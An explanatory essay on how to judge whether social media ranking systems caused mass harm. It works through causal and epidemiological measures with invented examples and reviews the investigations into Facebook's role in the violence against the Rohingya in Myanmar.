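# Establishing Whether Ranking and AI Systems Caused Mass Harm

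## What it means to say that an algorithm caused mass harm

Social media companies use software to choose which posts and videos each person sees. Over the past decade or so, journalists, researchers and victims have claimed that this software helped cause ethnic violence, political radicalization and other harm to very large numbers of people. People now make similar claims about chatbots and AI agents. Each of these causal claims implies something about what would have happened with different software, or with none, which is much harder to establish than the presence of hateful posts on a platform before an attack.

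Myanmar and YouTube became the standard cases. Facebook arrived in Myanmar in 2011. Survivors who later sued its owner, Meta, allege that it came pre-installed on phones and reached tens of millions of people while persecution of the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority, grew into genocide. Their allegations appear in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) explains that YouTube drew suspicion because extreme videos were easy to find there and recommendations appeared all over the site. Critics inferred that the site was radicalizing its viewers.

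### How engagement-based ranking works

A ranking system is software that decides which items a user sees and in what order. A recommender is a ranking system that suggests items the user did not ask for. Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking, which orders items by the predicted chance that the user will click, watch, comment or share. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains why in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Companies want revenue and returning users, but nobody can trace either to showing one post at one moment. Companies can measure engagement immediately for every post in the feed.

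*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), written by three Meta employees, explains how Facebook ranks posts by following an imaginary user named Juan. The system first collects more than a thousand candidate posts: those Juan's friends, groups and pages have shared since his last login, posts he missed earlier, and posts he has already seen that have since started a conversation among his friends. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Larger models then estimate how likely Juan is to like each post, comment on it and so on. The system combines these estimates into a single score for each post, sorts the posts by score, and finally breaks up runs of the same kind of content. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, still describes this sequence. X's "For You" feed draws candidates from accounts the user follows and from a worldwide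 pool, and also ranks them by a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

The core of the score is a sum:

*score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + (weight of a share × chance of a share) + …*

Models learn the chances from past behavior, mostly from how similar users reacted to similar posts. People at the company set the weights, which greatly affect the ranking. After Twitter published its formula in 2023, *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, calculated that a like counted as much as half a retweet and a reply as much as 27 retweets. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a recipe, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. Counting only these reactions, the recipe scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.027, or 0.087. An angry rumor with a 2% chance of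 a like, 2% of a retweet and 1% of a reply scores 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.27, or 0.30. The rumor ranks well above the recipe even though the user is five times as likely to like the recipe.

Facebook's 2018 ranking formula gave a reshare thirty times the weight of a like. In 2020, after staff found that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this again rewarded divisive posts, because arguments reliably attract comments, but the leaked documents do not show whether he is right.

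What Juan does with a post also feeds into the next round of predictions, for him and for people like him, and people who see one kind of post do well tend to write more of it. Because of this loop, a change in score does not produce an equal change in audience. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that their reach could have less than doubled or more than quadrupled. In his toy simulation, lowering the chance that a user sees a post by 10% barely changed how far it spread, while lowering it by 20% cut the spread tenfold. To find the effect of a ranking rule, someone therefore has to observe the system running and compare it with something else, because the source code alone is not enough.

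### From ranking to harm

A claim that ranking caused mass harm has to cover a chain of causes. Ranking changes what people see, which changes their beliefs or helps them coordinate. That in turn changes what they do, and their actions add up to large-scale harm.

The Ninth Circuit illustrated the Rohingya plaintiffs' theory with two posts by the same imaginary user, one a recipe for a traditional fish curry and the other a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy against Buddhists. The conspiracy story draws angry comments and shares, the software shows it to more people, and the user learns to post more conspiracies and fewer recipes. The theory is detailed about how the software affects what people see and write, but less detailed about how the posts led to violence. According to the complaint, the posts incited violence, and people in Myanmar were especially susceptible because they had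 little practice in judging what they read online.

Each link in the causal chain can fail even when the one before it holds. A rumor may reach mostly people who already believed it, most people who come to believe it will never attack anyone, and some attackers are soldiers under orders. But exposure can matter without changing anyone's beliefs if a post tells people who already hate their neighbors where and when to meet. And because a massacre needs few perpetrators, an effect too small to show up in an average could still cause deaths.

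The final link causes a problem for the experiments that companies run. In an ordinary test, a company gives a new feed to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. Narayanan notes that this works only if each user's behavior is independent of the others'. When one person's exposure changes other people's outcomes, statisticians call it interference. If the new feed helps to start a riot, the riot affects users of both feeds and people with no account, so the comparison may show no difference.

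### Four claims and their baselines

"Facebook caused the violence" can mean that Facebook's presence in the country caused it, that its ranking rule did, that its failure to moderate did, or that the people using it did. The complaint in *Doe* contains material for all four claims. They differ because each depends on a different counterfactual, which is what would have happened if one thing had been absent or different and everything else had stayed the same. The baseline is the specific alternative chosen for comparison.

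The baseline for judging the effect of the platform's existence is a country without the platform, where people would still have spread rumors by telephone, radio and perhaps a rival app.

Isolating the effect of a ranking rule means keeping the platform and its users the same and changing only the ordering. Amplification is the extra exposure an item gets under one ranking rule compared with a stated alternative. Tech Policy Press' *Making Amplification Measurable* therefore asks, "amplified relative to what?" The alternative might be a reverse chronological feed, a random selection, or last year's version of the same software. None of these is neutral. A chronological feed favors whoever posted most recently, and Instagram reported that before it introduced ranking in 2016, its users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in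 Court?*, the chronological baseline is clearest on a service with one central feed and a definite list of followed accounts, and less clear on Facebook.

The moderation claim holds the platform and its ranking rule fixed and adds a stated amount of moderation, such as a Burmese-language reporting tool (the plaintiffs say Facebook's was only in English) and enough reviewers who can read Burmese. This claim overlaps with the ranking claim because companies often handle a suspect post by moving it down the feed. Meta's *Explaining ranking* lists both removal and lower ranking as responses to content that Meta's systems predict to be objectionable. Anyone comparing the two claims has to decide which one covers demotion.

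Testing the claim about users means keeping the software the same, changing the people, and asking what this audience would have looked for, shared and done anyway. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compare two otherwise identical viewers, one who follows the recommender and one who ignores it. If the viewer who ignores it still watches videos at least as biased as the other's, the recommender added no bias, however biased its suggestions looked. In practice, the effects of users and ranking are hard to separate because, as the Ninth Circuit observed, the software boosts posts that people engage with, and people then engage with the posts it boosts.

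An invented case shows how much the choice matters. At six in the evening, a page in a small city posts that a shopkeeper from a minority group has poisoned the well. By midnight the post has reached 40,000 people and a crowd has burned down the shop. Suppose someone could rerun the evening with one or two things changed, and that a crowd forms only once the rumor has reached a certain number of people. Nobody knows that number, so the table shows results for two possible values.

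| What is different | People reached by midnight | Does the shop burn if a crowd takes 5,000? | Does it burn if a crowd takes 20,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Chronological feed | 10,000 | Yes | No |
| Moderators remove the post at nine | 8,000 | Yes | No |
| Chronological feed and removal at nine | 4,000 | No | No |
| No platform, only phones and word of mouth | 3,000 | No | No |
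| Nobody starts the rumor | 0 | No | No |

The ranking rule amplified the post by a factor of four compared with a chronological feed. Compared with last year's ranking rule, the factor would have been barely above one if that rule had reached 38,000 people. In the chronological row, the amplification is fourfold whichever threshold is right, but the shop survives under only one of them. Even a good measurement of amplification therefore covers only the first link of the chain and leaves open whether the ranking made a difference to the fire.

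### But-for causes and the two fires

Under the usual legal test, a factor is a "but-for" cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If it takes 20,000 people to form a crowd, all four factors in the table (the author's post, the platform, the ranking and the lack of moderation) are but-for causes. If it takes 5,000, only the post and the platform are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes several known problems with the test. First, it can be hard to prove what would have happened otherwise. In an old American case, a sailor fell from a boat that had no life preserver and drowned, and the court had to ask whether anybody would have thought to throw one, in time and far enough. Second, the test is vague, because it doesn't specify what to put in place of the act that is taken away. Third, it counts too many things as causes. Oxygen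 in the air over England was probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, but historians don't list it among the causes.

The but-for test can also exclude real causes. Suppose two fires start separately, merge and burn down a house, and either alone would have destroyed it. The house would have burned without the first fire, and also without the second, so by the but-for test neither fire caused the damage, a result courts reject. Harm is called overdetermined when two or more causes were each enough to produce it.

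The best-known repair is the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in 1985, building on work by H.L.A. Hart, Tony Honoré and John Mackie. Under this test, a factor is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. The set is a group of conditions that were all present and were together enough for the harm, and the factor is necessary if the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. The first fire, together with dry timber and oxygen, is enough to burn the house down, but timber and oxygen alone are not, so the first fire is a cause. The second fire is a cause for the same reason. If the second fire arrives after the house has burned down, it is not a cause, because one condition it needed, a standing house, is missing.

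The same is true of the invented shop if it takes 5,000 people to form a crowd. With engagement-based ranking, the rumor reaches enough people even if moderators remove it at nine. Without moderators, it reaches enough people even in a chronological feed. The shop is saved only if the feed is chronological and moderators remove the rumor. Neither the ranking nor the lack of moderation is therefore a but-for cause of the fire. But each completes a set of conditions sufficient for the fire, which makes it a contributing cause, meaning that it was part of what produced the harm even though other factors might have sufficed. A company could truthfully answer that a chronological feed would not have prevented the fire, even though its ranking rule helped cause it.

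Some lawyers try to defend the but-for test by describing the harm more exactly, as the burning of this shop at this hour in this manner. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object that with enough detail anything becomes a cause, even the hat the victim was wearing. The description still matters for mass harm, however. If an army had planned to clear the district the following week, a post might be a cause of an attack this week but make no difference to whether the minority lost its homes that month.

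NESS has its own limitations. Applying it requires knowing which conditions are sufficient, which Wright and Puppe base on laws of nature, and we have such laws for fire but not for riots. NESS also identifies whether something was a cause without measuring how much it contributed. The Stanford entry describes a victim whom one attacker stabs fatally while another inflicts a lesser wound, and reports that courts are inconsistent about whether the lesser wound counts as a cause of death. A platform operating beside an army may well be like the attacker who inflicts the lesser wound. Estimating the size of a contribution requires other measures, such as the share of cases that would not have occurred without the exposure (the attributable fraction) or the chance that a particular harm would not have occurred without it (the probability of necessity).

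### Cause, fault and liability

Causation concerns how a harm came about. Whether anyone behaved badly is a moral question, and whether anyone must pay compensation or go to prison is a legal one. Wright and Puppe blame much confusion on lawyers who use causal words for both causation and responsibility. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law, now separates "factual causation" from "scope of liability", and Wright and Puppe welcome the change.

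A company can be negligent even when its negligence made no difference to the harm. Suppose the crowd in the invented city had gathered by seven, and even a well-staffed team would have needed until nine to find the post. A company that employed nobody who could read the local language was careless, but its carelessness changed nothing that evening. Under the ordinary rule in CALI's *Negligence*, part of an American casebook, a lapse does not usually count as a cause of an injury if the same injury would have happened without it. One can still blame the company for the risk it took.

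A platform can also make a difference to whether harm occurs even though its owner did nothing wrong. For example, a platform might show posts in date order and remove incitement as fast as anyone reasonably could, but one rumor still gets through and a crowd forms that would not have formed if the city had been without the platform. The same is true of a telephone company whose lines carried the rumor.

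The law also limits liability for reasons that have little to do with whether a factor contributed to the harm. A later person who freely and deliberately does the harm can break the legal chain back to an earlier wrongdoer, which matters when soldiers and mobs did the killing. Under what Wright and Puppe call the "no worse off" limitation, a wrongdoer who did contribute may escape responsibility if the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway because of conditions nobody was responsible for. A statute can also end a case before the court considers the evidence. A lower court dismissed the Rohingya plaintiffs' suit because they had filed it too late. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground, Section 230, a US law that protects online companies from claims treating them as the publisher of what others post. For that purpose, the judges took the plausible allegations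 as true and did not decide whether Facebook's ranking had contributed to the violence.

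## How much of a harm can be put down to one cause

Statisticians and epidemiologists have developed several ways to estimate how much of a harm one cause accounts for, mostly in studies of drugs and diseases. Each measures something different, and even experts confuse them.

In an invented country, ten million adults use the same social media feed. Over one year, 100 in every million of them, or 1,000 people, take part in an ethnic attack. With a different feed and everything else the same, 80 in every million, or 800 people, would have done so.

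### Potential outcomes and the attributable fraction

One way to define a causal effect is to give each person two potential outcomes, what they would do with the deployed feed and what they would do with the alternative. The statistician Donald Rubin promoted this approach in 1974, according to *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021). The feed makes a difference to anyone whose two outcomes differ. Nobody can check this directly, because each person lives through the year only once.

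Groups are easier to study. If p1 is the rate of violence under the deployed feed and p0 is the rate under the alternative, the average effect is p1 − p0, here 20 per million, and the risk ratio (RR) is p1/p0, here 1.25. Both figures are accurate, so the company could report that its feed raised the average user's chance of committing violence by 0.002 percentage points, while a critic could reply that it raised the number of perpetrators by a quarter.

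Dividing the average effect by p1 gives the attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not have occurred otherwise:

*attributable fraction = (p1 − p0) / p1 = 1 − 1/RR*

In the invented country this is 20/100, so the feed accounts for 200 of the 1,000 perpetrators.

The calculation takes p0 as given, but researchers usually have to estimate it from people who used something else. The estimate is wrong if those people already differed from the system's users in how prone they were to violence, a problem called confounding. Dawid and Musio give the example of a doctor who prefers one of two treatments for sicker patients. Patients who get that treatment will do worse even if the two are equally good. Similarly, people who are already angry may seek out the angriest feed. Assigning feeds at random removes this problem.

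Attributable fractions for different causes do not have to add up to 100%. If it takes 20,000 people to form a crowd, each of the four but-for causes of the invented shop fire has an attributable fraction of 100%. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a common mistake in cancer research, which is to conclude that 75% of breast cancer is unexplained because the major known risk factors have an attributable fraction of about 25%. Likewise, if the fraction for the feed is 20%, other causes are not limited to the remaining 80%, since old hatreds might have been necessary for all 1,000 perpetrators.

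### From a share of cases to a single case

Dawid and Musio distinguish the effects of causes from the causes of effects. In their example, a woman named Juanita developed diabetes after taking the cholesterol drug Lipitor for three years. Before she started, her doctor could have estimated her risk by comparing similar people who did and did not take the drug. Now that she has taken it and fallen ill, it is still uncertain whether the drug caused her diabetes, and rates alone may not settle that.

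The probability of necessity here is the chance that a given perpetrator would have attacked nobody under the other feed. To see why rates do not fix this number, divide the people in the invented country according to their potential outcomes. Some would commit violence under either feed and some only under the deployed feed, and together they number 1,000. There may also be people whom the deployed feed kept from violence, meaning that they would have attacked someone only under the alternative. They and the people who would be violent under either feed must total 800. Many combinations fit:

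| Kept from violence by the deployed feed | Violent under either feed | Violent only under the deployed feed | Chance that the feed was necessary for a given perpetrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| 300 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 500 | 300 | 700 | 70% |
| 800 | 0 | 1,000 | 100% |

In every row, there are 100 perpetrators per million under one feed and 80 under the other, so researchers could not distinguish the rows by comparing the two rates in an experiment, however large.

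Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the general limits. If there is no confounding and p1 is at least as large as p0, then:

*(p1 − p0) / p1 ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (the smaller of p1 and 1 − p0) / p1*

For a rare harm, p1 is far smaller than 1 − p0, so the upper limit is p1/p1, which is 1. The probability of necessity for each perpetrator in the invented country is therefore between 20% and 100%. Tian and Pearl showed that nobody can narrow these limits without further data or assumptions. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) makes the same point about drug litigation, where even the best possible data on a drug's effects would leave a range of probabilities.

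The range disappears if we assume monotonicity, which means that the exposure never prevents the harm. Only the first row of the table is then possible, and the probability of necessity equals the attributable fraction, 20%. Monotonicity is less obviously true of a feed than of a poison, because a feed that spreads a rumor might also keep some young men at home watching videos on the night of a riot, or give a low rank to a call to gather that a chronological feed would have put at the top. But for the feed to be more likely than not necessary in a typical case, it would have to stop more than 300 people who would otherwise have attacked, while still raising violence overall. Without evidence of such people, a figure near 20% is the more reasonable guess.

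Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, which here is the chance that a peaceful user of the alternative feed would have turned violent with the deployed one. Under monotonicity, this chance is about 20 in a million. The deployed feed can therefore be necessary for the violence of a fifth of the perpetrators while turning almost none of its users violent.

Other data can narrow the range, sometimes greatly. Tian and Pearl give an example with invented numbers. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients die when given a drug and 14 of every 1,000 die without it, so the attributable fraction is only 12.5%. Outside the experiment, half of all patients choose the drug. Of every 1,000 who choose it, 2 die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who decline it. The experiment implies that 28 of every 2,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug. But the 1,000 who decline it already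 account for all 28 deaths, so nobody who chose it would have died without it. The drug therefore caused both deaths among its users, and the probability of necessity is 100%.

For a feed, the equivalent would be a randomized experiment combined with records of people who chose their own feed. Information about the steps between cause and effect can also help. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the limits using incomplete knowledge of how the variables affect one another.

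### Why courts look for a doubled risk

In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Suppose the victims' families sue the company separately for each attack, and the court accepts monotonicity. The chance that the feed was necessary is 20% in each case, so the families lose all 1,000 cases, even though 200 of the perpetrators would not have attacked anyone under the other feed.

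The attributable fraction is 1 − 1/(risk ratio), so it exceeds one half when the risk ratio exceeds 2. Some courts have therefore accepted a doubled risk as enough to let a jury decide whether an exposure caused a particular person's illness, according to *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for US judges. Courts disagree about whether a doubling is also required.

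The rule can be as harsh on defendants as on claimants. If the alternative feed would have led to 45 perpetrators per million, the risk ratio would be 2.2 and the attributable fraction 55%. The company could then lose all 1,000 cases, including 450 in which the perpetrator would have been violent anyway. Some legal scholars would award damages in proportion to the probability of causation, but most courts have resisted this, according to *Differential Etiology* (Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, 2021).

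If there is no confounding, a risk ratio above 2 guarantees that the probability of necessity for a typical case is above 50%, whether or not monotonicity holds. But a ratio below 2 does not mean the probability is below 50%, because the attributable fraction is only a lower limit on it. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, concludes that a ratio below 2 cannot on its own settle whether causation is more likely than not.

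Facts about the individual also change the probability that the exposure was the cause. Green and colleagues imagine a disease for which genes account for half the cases that occur without the exposure. If a patient does not have those genes, a risk ratio above 1.5 might be enough to show that the exposure was more likely than not the cause. Similarly, suppose that in the invented country 650 of the 800 people who would have been violent anyway were militiamen following orders, and that the feed made no difference to the militias. That leaves 350 other perpetrators, 200 of whom attacked because of the feed. For a perpetrator known to have had no link to a militia, the chance that the feed was necessary is therefore 200/350, or 57%. Learning who the attackers were can help a claim more than estimating the average effect more precisely.

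### When the feed played a part but changed no total

If the attributable fraction is 20%, the feed may still have played a part in more than 20% of cases. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins made this point in the 1980s by separating excess cases from etiologic cases. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) explains the difference. In an excess case, the harm would not have happened by the end of the study without the exposure. In an etiologic case, the exposure was a cause of the harm when it happened, even if something else would have produced the same harm later in the study. Every excess case is etiologic, but the reverse is not true.

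Suppose that 500 of the 800 people who would have been violent under either feed attacked their neighbors in March because of a rumor the feed promoted. Under the other feed, they would have attacked in October over a land dispute. The feed was then a cause of what 700 of the 1,000 perpetrators did, although switching feeds would have reduced the year's total by only 200. The 500 could be any number from 0 to 800 without changing either feed's annual rate, so even under monotonicity, the feed may have played a part in anything from 20% to 100% of cases. This problem resembles overdetermination, except that the second cause would have taken effect months after the first.

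According to *Causal models in epidemiology*, the usual methods generally understate the share of cases in which an exposure was involved, by an unknown amount. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, Greenland (1999) writes that one of the most common errors expert witnesses make is to treat the attributable fraction as the probability of causation, and that this error has entered precedents and legislation. The error matters because courts also count an exposure as a cause if it made the harm happen sooner, as *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains. By that standard, a risk ratio of 1.25 is compatible with a probability of causation well above one half.

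The right number depends on its use. A regulator deciding whether to require the other feed may want to know that there would be 200 fewer perpetrators over the year. Someone attacked in March wants to know whether the feed helped cause that attack, and an annual total can't answer that.

### What breaks the sums

Giving each person two potential outcomes assumes that only their own feed affects them. If other people's feeds also affect them, which is called **interference**, each person has a potential outcome for every possible assignment of feeds to people. With two feeds and only ten people, there are 1,024 possible assignments.

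Interference between users can cause a large error. Suppose the rate of violence would be 80 per million if everybody had the alternative feed. Having the deployed feed adds 4 per million to a user's own risk, and living among people who all have it adds another 16, so the rate is 100 per million if everybody has it. The company then switches a random half of its users to the alternative. Everyone now lives among a mixed population, which adds about 8 instead of 16, so the rate is 92 per million among people who kept the feed and 88 among those who lost it. The measured effect is 4 per million, an attributable fraction of about 4%, but switching everybody would have prevented 20 per million. Interference can also exaggerate an effect, for example if the feed only changes which members of a gang carry out an attack that the gang has already planned.

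**Tipping points.** In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a hundred people in a square. One will riot whatever the others do, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to ninety-nine, so all hundred riot. But if the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, only the first person riots.

Suppose a post makes that one person slightly readier to join in, which turns the second crowd into the first. The post adds 99 rioters, most of whom may never have seen it, yet a survey of attitudes in the square would find almost no effect. In a crowd where nobody is willing to start, the same post would add no rioters. A post's average effect on attitudes is therefore a poor guide to its effect on collective violence.

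Tipping points also mean that researchers should count events rather than people. If the 1,000 perpetrators acted in 50 riots of 20 people each, and 40 of those riots would have happened under the other feed, the attributable fraction is still 20%. But the feed was necessary only in the other ten riots, where it was necessary for everyone who took part. Researchers then have only 50 events to learn from instead of ten million independent people, so a few chance events could change the result.

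**Effects concentrated in a small group.** Suppose that 100,000 of the country's adults already belong to extremist groups. They would account for 100 of the 800 perpetrators under the alternative feed, and they account for 300 of the 1,000 under the deployed feed. Everyone else accounts for 700 either way. The risk ratio is 3 for the extremists and 1 for everyone else, so the national ratio of 1.25 describes neither group. Only a perpetrator from an extremist group would pass the doubling test, and the others would have no case against the feed. Green and colleagues cite a similar calculation from medicine, in which a ratio of 1.5 can come from a fivefold risk in a tenth of the population and almost no increase in the rest.

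The figure of 80 per million is an assumption. If all ten million adults use the deployed feed, the country has no unexposed adults from whom to estimate it. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers comparing smokers with one another would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Comparing heavy and light users of a feed has the same weakness, because both groups are exposed. Light users also live among heavy users, so the feed may affect them indirectly.

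Researchers then have to estimate p0 from another country, an earlier year or a region that the platform reached late, all of which differ in other ways. The result is sensitive to which comparison they choose. The feed accounts for 5% of perpetrators if p0 is 95 per million, and 40% if it is 60.

### The Bradford Hill considerations

All of these measures assume that the exposure can cause the harm. To judge whether it can, epidemiologists often use nine considerations that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965: strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, biological gradient, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. Hill thought none of them was conclusive or indispensable. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, object to using such lists to decide whether an effect exists, and prefer to treat causal inference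 as measuring an effect's size. The list is still useful for organizing evidence about ranking systems, but some of its items apply to them much better than others.

Temporality, the requirement that a cause come before its effect, carries over unchanged. A ranking change in June cannot have caused a riot in May. But the requirement is easy to misapply, because rising tension also makes people write and share more hateful posts. A surge of such posts before an attack may be an early sign of violence that was already coming rather than its cause.

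Experiments may be more practical for ranking systems than for poisons, because researchers cannot ethically give people a substance they believe is toxic, whereas companies change their feeds all the time. The difficulties are that changing one person's feed can also affect other people (interference), and that rare outcomes require enormous samples.

Consistency means that different researchers find the same thing in different places. It is still valuable evidence, but a platform changes more than a chemical does. Two studies of Facebook's feed could reach different results only because one was done before the company reduced the weight it gave to reshares. A gradient, meaning that more exposure brings more harm, is even weaker evidence. Heavy use can result from extreme views, and near a tipping point a small increase in exposure can have more effect than a large one elsewhere.

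Strength matters because a large effect is hard to attribute to other causes. Hill and Richard Doll found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer about ten times as often as nonsmokers, and a hidden difference between the groups would need a very strong effect to produce that ratio. Modest confounding could easily produce a ratio of 1.25, and Green and colleagues cite epidemiologists who distrust observational ratios below 2 or even 3. But a low ratio does not rule out a cause, because the ratio also depends on how common the harm is for other reasons. If the invented country had been peaceful, with 5 perpetrators per million under the alternative feed, the same 20 extra per million would have produced a ratio of 5.

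Plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, and analogy help least. It is easy to tell a believable story in which a feed leads to violence. Comparisons with earlier media can suggest what to look for, but they cannot show that the same thing happened again.

Specificity is a close match between one cause and one effect. Asbestosis, for example, does not occur without asbestos, so the diagnosis identifies the cause. Ethnic violence has many causes, but individual attacks sometimes have a distinctive feature that points to one source. If attackers repeat a false detail that appeared only in posts on one platform, investigators can trace the detail to that platform. They would still need to find out whether the attackers saw the posts because the platform's ranking system promoted them or because friends shared them.

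## What investigators found about Facebook in Myanmar

Nobody ran an experiment in Myanmar, so the case against Facebook there rests on interviews, archived posts and some leaked company documents. Investigators gathered most of this material after the army had driven more than 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. UN bodies, journalists and human rights groups have all drawn conclusions from it, but people who quote them often miss that they were answering different questions.

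### How Facebook arrived

Myanmar's military junta censored all publishing until 2011, when a nominally civilian government began reforms. Only about 0.23% of the population used the internet then, according to estimates in Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), and most of them already had Facebook accounts. Matt Schissler, an academic who was working in Yangon in 2014, writes that a SIM card cost nearly $1,000 early in the decade and just over $1 by early 2014. Within a year nearly 60% of people owned a mobile phone, and by 2016 more than 80% did. Shopkeepers often set up profiles for their customers on phones that already had Facebook installed. Facebook had no serious rival, and its users grew from an estimated 10 million in 2016 to 20 million in 2018.

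The persecution of the Rohingya began long before Facebook existed. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018) describes expulsions in the 1970s and 1990s, laws that left most Rohingya stateless, and decades of restrictions on travel and marriage. In 2012, two waves of violence in Rakhine State, in the west of the country, killed at least 192 people and displaced more than 140,000, mostly Rohingya. A Rakhine nationalist party, groups of radical monks and some officials had stirred up hostility beforehand with publications, rallies and boycotts of Muslim shops. The International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, noticed inflammatory talk online that June but thought too few people had internet access for it to have been decisive.

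Facebook's role is easier to see in the July 2014 riots in Mandalay. A false rumor spread online that two Muslim tea shop owners had raped a Buddhist employee. Wirathu, a well-known nationalist monk, shared it on his Facebook page and told Burmese people to be ready. Four days of violence left two people dead, and the authorities blocked Facebook in the city.

In October 2016 a Rohingya armed group, ARSA, attacked three border police posts. The army responded with what it called clearance operations, and 87,000 people fled to Bangladesh. ARSA attacked again on August 25, 2017, killing 12 members of the security forces. Within hours, soldiers began a campaign against hundreds of Rohingya villages, often with help from local Rakhine Buddhists. They killed thousands of people, committed rape on a massive scale and wholly or partly destroyed at least 392 villages. Nearly 725,000 Rohingya had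 fled by the following August.

### Who investigated, and how

The UN Human Rights Council created its Fact-Finding Mission in March 2017, before the worst attacks, to establish the facts about abuses, mainly by the security forces, so that the perpetrators would face justice. Its three members examined Facebook only as part of their work on hate speech, and had not been asked to assess any company. Myanmar's government never officially answered their requests to enter the country, so they and their staff carried out 875 interviews with victims and eyewitnesses elsewhere, and checked the accounts against satellite images, photographs and documents. They accepted a finding if reliable, consistent information would lead an ordinarily prudent person to the same conclusion, which is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Christopher Sidoti, one of the three, later told Amnesty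 that they had no information about how Facebook's algorithms worked.

Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR (2018), an organization that advises companies on social responsibility. BSR considered how Facebook might affect internationally recognized rights, including freedom of assembly, children's rights and freedom from discrimination. It did not directly address whether the company had caused or contributed to the abuses. Facebook published the assessment in November 2018. At the time, Warofka (2018) acknowledged on the company's behalf, in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, that it had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

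Journalists focused on the posts and the people behind them. In August 2018, Reuters and the Human Rights Center at Berkeley's law school analyzed more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. Two months later, The New York Times reported that hundreds of military personnel had run a covert campaign going back about five years. According to Amnesty International's account, they created fake accounts and pages about news and celebrities, then filled them with inflammatory posts timed for when most people were online.

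A second UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), gathers evidence for use in court and analyzed the military's coordinated hate speech against the Rohingya on Facebook. IIMM's *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar* lists this analysis among the material it gave both sides at the International Court of Justice, which ruled in November 2026 that Myanmar had committed genocide. Evidence of a coordinated campaign helps establish the military's responsibility, but it is less useful for a claim about ranking, because an organization with hundreds of people posting for it can reach a large audience under many ranking rules.

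Amnesty set out to examine the algorithms themselves. In the first half of 2022, its researchers interviewed 10 Rohingya activists and refugees and 12 other people, including former Meta staff. They also studied the Facebook Papers, internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. Meta, citing litigation, declined to answer their questions about the period before the 2017 attacks.

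### What they concluded

The best-known conclusion came before any of these reports. In March 2018 the Mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, spoke to reporters about social media, by which he meant Facebook. Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018) quotes him, and the table lists his words alongside the later statements.

| Speaker and date | Key words | What the words apply to |
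|---|---|---|
| Darusman, March 2018 | "determining role"; "substantively contributed" | The second phrase applies to acrimony, dissension and conflict among the public |
| The Mission's reports, August and September 2018 | "significant"; "significantly contributed" | The spread of hate speech; tension and a climate in which people may be more receptive to calls for violence |
| BSR, November 2018 | "linked to" | Violence offline |
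| Facebook, November 2018 | "weren't doing enough" | Preventing others from using the platform to incite violence |
| Amnesty, September 2022 | "substantially contributed" | Harm to the Rohingya's human rights, including the violence of 2017 |

"Determining" suggests that events would have gone differently without Facebook. The Mission's written report, five months later, called the role "significant" instead. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) explains that the Mission was discussing how hatred spread. The Mission also called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people who wanted to spread it. Later writers have applied "significant" to the killing. In summarizing the report, Amnesty writes that the Mission found social media's role in the atrocities was significant, and Schissler writes that it found a "significant," even "determining," role in the genocide.

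In its longer report, the Mission also described particular incidents connecting posts with violence, and called the link between hate speech and real-world violence "more than circumstantial." But it did not determine how large the effect was, and recommended an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

BSR's phrase "linked to" could mean anything from a coincidence in time to a but-for cause, and BSR added that the relationship between posts and offline harm was not fully understood. Facebook admitted fault in its moderation, which does not imply that its ranking had spread anything or that better moderation would have saved anyone.

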